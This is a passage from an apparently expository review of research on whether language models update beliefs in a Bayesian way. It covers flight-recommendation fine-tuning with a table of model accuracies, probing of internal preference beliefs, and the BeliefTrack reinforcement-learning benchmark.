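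Each user has one of five fixed attitudes to high values of each of the four features: a strong or weak liking, a strong or weak dislike, or no preference. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one with no preferences. The program starts by treating them all as equally likely, then discards those who would not have made the choices it has seen. For example, if the three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest, the program rules out everyone who prefers expensive flights.

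On new sets of flights, the program's recommendations were right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. An earlier version of the work, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, had found that Google's Gemma 2 models did not improve as they saw more choices. The new study found little improvement in most of the eight models it tested. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45 to 58 per cent, while people in the same task rose from 39 to 47. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

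The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. None of the training examples involved hotels or shopping. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round. Guessing would score 33% on flights.

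| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian program | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian program | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian program | 68 | 59 | 69 |

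A program that makes educated guesses, and is sometimes wrong, works better as a teacher than one that is always right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain while evidence is scarce. There may also be a simpler statistical reason. Suppose the evidence so far leaves a 50 per cent chance that the user wants the first flight, 30 per cent for the second and 20 per cent for the third. The program will name the first flight every time, while a teacher that knows the answer will name it in only half of such cases. A model would need more examples to learn the best choice from the second teacher, because that teacher's answers depend partly on information the model could not have had.

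The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so improvement there is a modest form of transfer. The shopping task is a better test because it uses descriptions of real products and nobody has an exact Bayesian program for it. Training directly on shopping worked even better, but it requires data from the new task.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices. Models trained on the Bayesian program beat the untrained ones in some model families but not others, so a good prior about people was sometimes as useful as learning to update. The models trained on the Bayesian program also beat the program itself, which assumed that people always follow their stated preferences, when many of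 the participants did not.

### Did the training create usable beliefs?

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs inside the trained models, mainly Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian program made the same recommendation as the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the program's last choice 17 per cent.

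The researchers trained linear readouts to estimate the user's preferences from the network's activity. They then replaced part of that activity with a pattern typical of users who, for example, strongly prefer low prices. If the model relies on this belief, its recommendation should change when the new belief favours a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The version trained on the Bayesian program did so in 77 per cent of cases, with the two situations weighted equally, while the other version was close to chance at 52 per cent.

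They also had an ordinary program choose the best flight for each set of beliefs from the readouts. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 84 to 86 per cent for the version trained on that program, and from 69 to 78 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers therefore left more information unused, much as the models in the strategy games failed to act on what they had inferred. In the version trained on the Bayesian program, most of the remaining error seems to lie in the beliefs themselves, although an imperfect readout could give the same result.

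The trained model's probabilities were more extreme than the ideal ones, as this training should make them. The Bayesian program always picks a single flight, even when that flight is only slightly better than the others, so a model that imitated it perfectly would put all its probability on that flight. Getting calibrated probabilities would require training the model on the program's probabilities as well as its choices.

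### Rewarding correct updates

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two tasks. In the first, the model sees sets of three numbers, each set marked yes or no according to a hidden rule. After each set, it must name every listed rule that is still possible. If (3, 8, 1) is marked no, for example, "the sum is greater than 10" is no longer possible. In the second, the model uses instrument readings to narrow down the possible faults in an electrical circuit.

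The researchers measured three kinds of failure. A model might change its answer when new evidence rules nothing out. It might fail to revise its answer when the prompt corrects an earlier result, which can make a rejected rule possible again. Or it might change its answer in response to a remark that contains no evidence, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong rule.

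Qwen2.5-7B failed at least 97 per cent of cases of every kind. The newer Qwen3.5-9B failed 43 to 95 per cent. A case counted as a failure if any of three attempts was wrong, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, a reported rate of 47 per cent would mean a failure rate of about 19 per cent per attempt. Adding detailed belief-tracking instructions to the prompt helped in some cases and did harm in others.

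During training, each model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a program scored each answer by its overlap with the correct set of rules. If the correct set is A and C, an answer of A, C and D scores 2/3, because the two sets contain three different rules in total and share two of them. This partial credit worked better than rewarding only perfect answers. For Qwen3.5-9B trained on number rules, the average failure rate over both tasks fell from 65 to 18 per cent with partial credit and to 31 per cent without it.

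Training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9 per cent across both models and tasks. The reduction was about 87 per cent on the task a model had trained on and 55 per cent on the other. The tests used rules and faults that had not appeared in training. The models also became better at ignoring misleading remarks, although none of the training examples contained any, so they had learned something more general than the answers to one task. Scores on general mathematics and knowledge tests barely changed.

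Xu and colleagues then tried to produce the same improvement without training. They measured how training had changed a network's activity and added the average change to the untrained model's activity as it answered. This reduced failures on number rules by 49 to 92 per cent, but they had chosen the best settings using the same examples. With those settings kept fixed, failures on the circuit task fell by 13 to 24 per cent.

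BeliefTrack tests only part of belief updating. Every hypothesis is either possible or ruled out, so a model never has to judge how strongly a piece of evidence favours one over another. The prompt also lists all the candidate rules or faults. A model could therefore score perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities for a coin or miss an unlisted interval rule. Qiu and colleagues trained models on a task that requires weighing uncertain preferences, but only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They leave open whether the benefit would extend to larger models or to models already trained to reason.
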